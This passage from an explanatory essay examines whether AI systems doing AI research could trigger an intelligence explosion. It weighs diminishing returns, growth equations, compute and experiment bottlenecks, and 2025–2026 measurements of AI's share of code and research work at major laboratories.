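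### Returns on reinvested intelligence

If research gets harder, the loop slows, but whether it stops depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows. Yudkowsky framed the question this way in 2013 and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to *k* further neutrons. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

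Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in the same terms. If thinking brings back less than was put in, there is an "intelligence fizzle". If it brings back slightly more, AI progress looks like ordinary economic growth, perhaps faster. If it brings back much more, there is an explosion. He expected the third, partly because human evolution had not needed longer and longer to produce large gains in intelligence. He also warned that the reactor was only an illustration, and that nobody understood minds as well as Fermi had understood uranium.

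Thorstad's semiconductor figure looks less damaging if AGIs do the research. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, or roughly 14 percent per doubling. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers, but twice the computing capacity can run twice as many AGIs. The workforce could therefore double each time while the work grew by only 14 percent. In Yudkowsky's 1996 model, where ten doublings take just under four years, the extra work would stretch the total to about four years and eight months. The doublings would slow down only if each took more than twice as much research as the last.

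This calculation relies on assumptions that favor Loosemore and Goertzel's argument. It counts every copy as a full extra researcher, although copies may duplicate one another's work, and it assumes the old trend will continue even though transistors are already close to the size of atoms. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison for AI software and also conclude, from limited data, that a growing workforce could outweigh diminishing returns.

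The calculation also leaves out delays, and Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor shows how much they can matter. The reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and took two minutes to double its output, because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. New chips also involve a long delay, since somebody has to build the factories and then make the chips. If that takes two years for each doubling, ten doublings take 20 years, however many AGIs are working on the designs. Thorstad gives the same figure for intelligence that doubles every two years, and considers that too slow for what most writers mean by an explosion, though Loosemore and Goertzel would count it as one. Much faster growth would have to come mainly from software, because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once.

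## What later models and measurements show about the disputed points

### Automation before AGI

Loosemore and Goertzel expected growth to continue as usual until a machine could do a top researcher's whole job. No laboratory has such a machine yet, but companies already use their AI systems to do parts of the work of building the next ones. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. At Google, AI wrote 25 percent of new code in October 2024 and 50 percent a year later, and the share has since reached 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

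Writing code is only part of research. In March 2026, AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. By August it completed 26 percent. If this is a share of staff time, AI did its part instantly, and people took as long as before to do the rest, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up, so most of the gain would come after AI had taken over most of the work.

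AI also does better at some parts of research than at others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Anthropic's models with human researchers at making research decisions. The models of 2025 won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. The feedback loop has started without a clear moment at which a machine first matched the best human researchers, and there may never be one.

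Copying AI systems, which Loosemore and Goertzel thought scarce hardware might limit at first, looks more practical than it did in 2011. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches the level of top researchers, one leading developer's existing chips could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Taking that as a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI's capacity equals 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten.

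OpenAI would have to take all that capacity away from its customers, and an expert-level AI would have to need no more computing power than present models. But even if each copy needed a hundred times as many tokens, the same chips could run 200,000 AI researchers. A shortage of hardware therefore seems unlikely to prevent copying, though it is harder to estimate how much the copies would achieve.

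### Diminishing returns

Loosemore and Goertzel did not consider whether each improvement would need more research than the last, which Thorstad later made one of his main objections. Economists have a standard equation for this, from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord explains how recent writers have applied it to AI:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

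Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the useful work it gets from a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The positive exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find as A rises.

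With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is less than 1, so A grows by a smaller percentage each year. AI researchers change this, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. If C is a fixed stock of computing, then L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ·C^λ is constant, the exponent 1+λ−β now determines whether the doublings of A speed up or slow down. If it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

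The table shows how long A takes to grow a thousandfold if it starts at a growth rate of 1 per year, compounded continuously. If that rate held, A would multiply by about 2.7 in a year.

| Exponent on A | First doubling | Last doubling (500 to 1,000) | Whole thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.8 months | 2.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| 0.8 | 8.9 months | 31 months | 14.9 years |

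The first doublings differ by only about a month, but the slowest rise takes four times as long as the fastest. All three are well within the century that Loosemore and Goertzel allow. With an exponent of 0.5 the rise would take 61 years, and with an exponent of 0 it would take about a thousand. Diminishing returns therefore have to be severe to invalidate the essay's conclusion, though mild ones can make a forecast of rapid change wrong.

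To find out which case applies, researchers estimate the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times A doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The first doubling of A would take 4.5 months and each later one about 76 percent as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take about 18 months, slightly less than in the essay's fast case.

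These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90 percent credible interval extends below 1. The average value of λ behind the calculation is 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although λ cannot exceed 1 in Jones's theory. One possible reason is that companies' stocks of chips grew along with their staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from computing. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias and of another in the opposite direction, because most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make to a model after its initial training.

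Even a correct value of r would describe efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls this model's process a "labour explosion" because a thousandfold rise in A means a thousand times as much work from the same chips, not a mind at 1,000H. He thinks real progress could be faster, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to counting researchers as interchangeable. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving only capability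 spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew values from the published evidence, 49 percent of runs ended in an explosion, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability that one will occur. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency has been improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model still cannot represent thinking beyond the human level, because it equates doing a task better with doing it more efficiently.

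### Experiments and training runs

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. As McCluskey's objection implies, a laboratory's budget at any one time is weak evidence of whether researchers or experiments limit its progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked instead at how budgets changed as prices changed. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay.

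They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits research, however many AI researchers a company runs.

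Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted computing in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, it was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Experiments at that scale require more computing as the models grow.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that each company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. They based this on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they admit that their estimate for this version could be badly wrong if the number did change.

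Much depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full scale give the right answer, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-scale test. AI researchers already use small experiments for some questions, but Chan and colleagues say nobody has enough data to know whether the need for larger experiments will keep growing.

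Even with experiments that need little compute, developers would still have to wait for a new model, since the longest training runs take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency would be doubling in about 12 days by the tenth doubling. A company whose training runs last three months could keep up only if each run brought several doublings or if it found improvements that needed no new run. Engineers can already improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the training itself, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. Goertzel's forecast of significantly superhuman AI within six to 12 months of human-level AI leaves time for two to four three-month training runs.

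Ord calls the time for one turn of the feedback loop the generation time. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects such quick changes to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. He thinks the generation time will fall as AI takes over from people and then reach a minimum. Growth would speed up while the generation time fell, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off. An explosion in the essay's sense is still possible with a minimum generation time. If every generation took three months and doubled efficiency, a thousandfold rise would take two and a half years.

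Chips take longer to improve than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that bringing a new chip technology into production takes many months and building a factory takes years. But Forethought thinks improvements in chip technology are more likely than improvements in software to produce accelerating progress on their own, and puts the chances at roughly 65 percent for chip technology and 50 percent for software. In the past, each doubling of spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, despite the falling productivity that Thorstad describes. Loosemore and Goertzel's preference for hardware may therefore be sound on whether an explosion happens at all, but it is a poor reason to expect a quick one.

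### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. One point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, corresponds to a roughly 15 percent gain in software efficiency. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes about 15 percent more research. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without more people or chips if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than 15 percent more productive.

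Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

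The engineers estimated the fourfold figure themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. If the true figure was twofold, the gain was only about 4 percent a point. The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate in their formula would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain. This is the same number that Tadepalli found to matter most.

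The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. This evidence suggests that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over the whole period, but may be approaching the point where it could. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question, because returns may rise or fall later.

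An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at writing code and making training more efficient, tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The resulting AI would fall short of the all-round scientist that Loosemore and Goertzel describe.

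In November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI systems there help researchers design new models, generate training data and find bugs. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own.

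AI could make a major contribution without accelerating progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, its help may only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, a much faster pace than before. The number of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, because the models differ partly in how they trade speed against depth.

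The Decoder reports a more direct comparison from elsewhere in Google, where developers working with AI agents completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. But that was a single engineering task, and AI would have to speed up at least five-sixths of the work to make research as a whole six times as fast.
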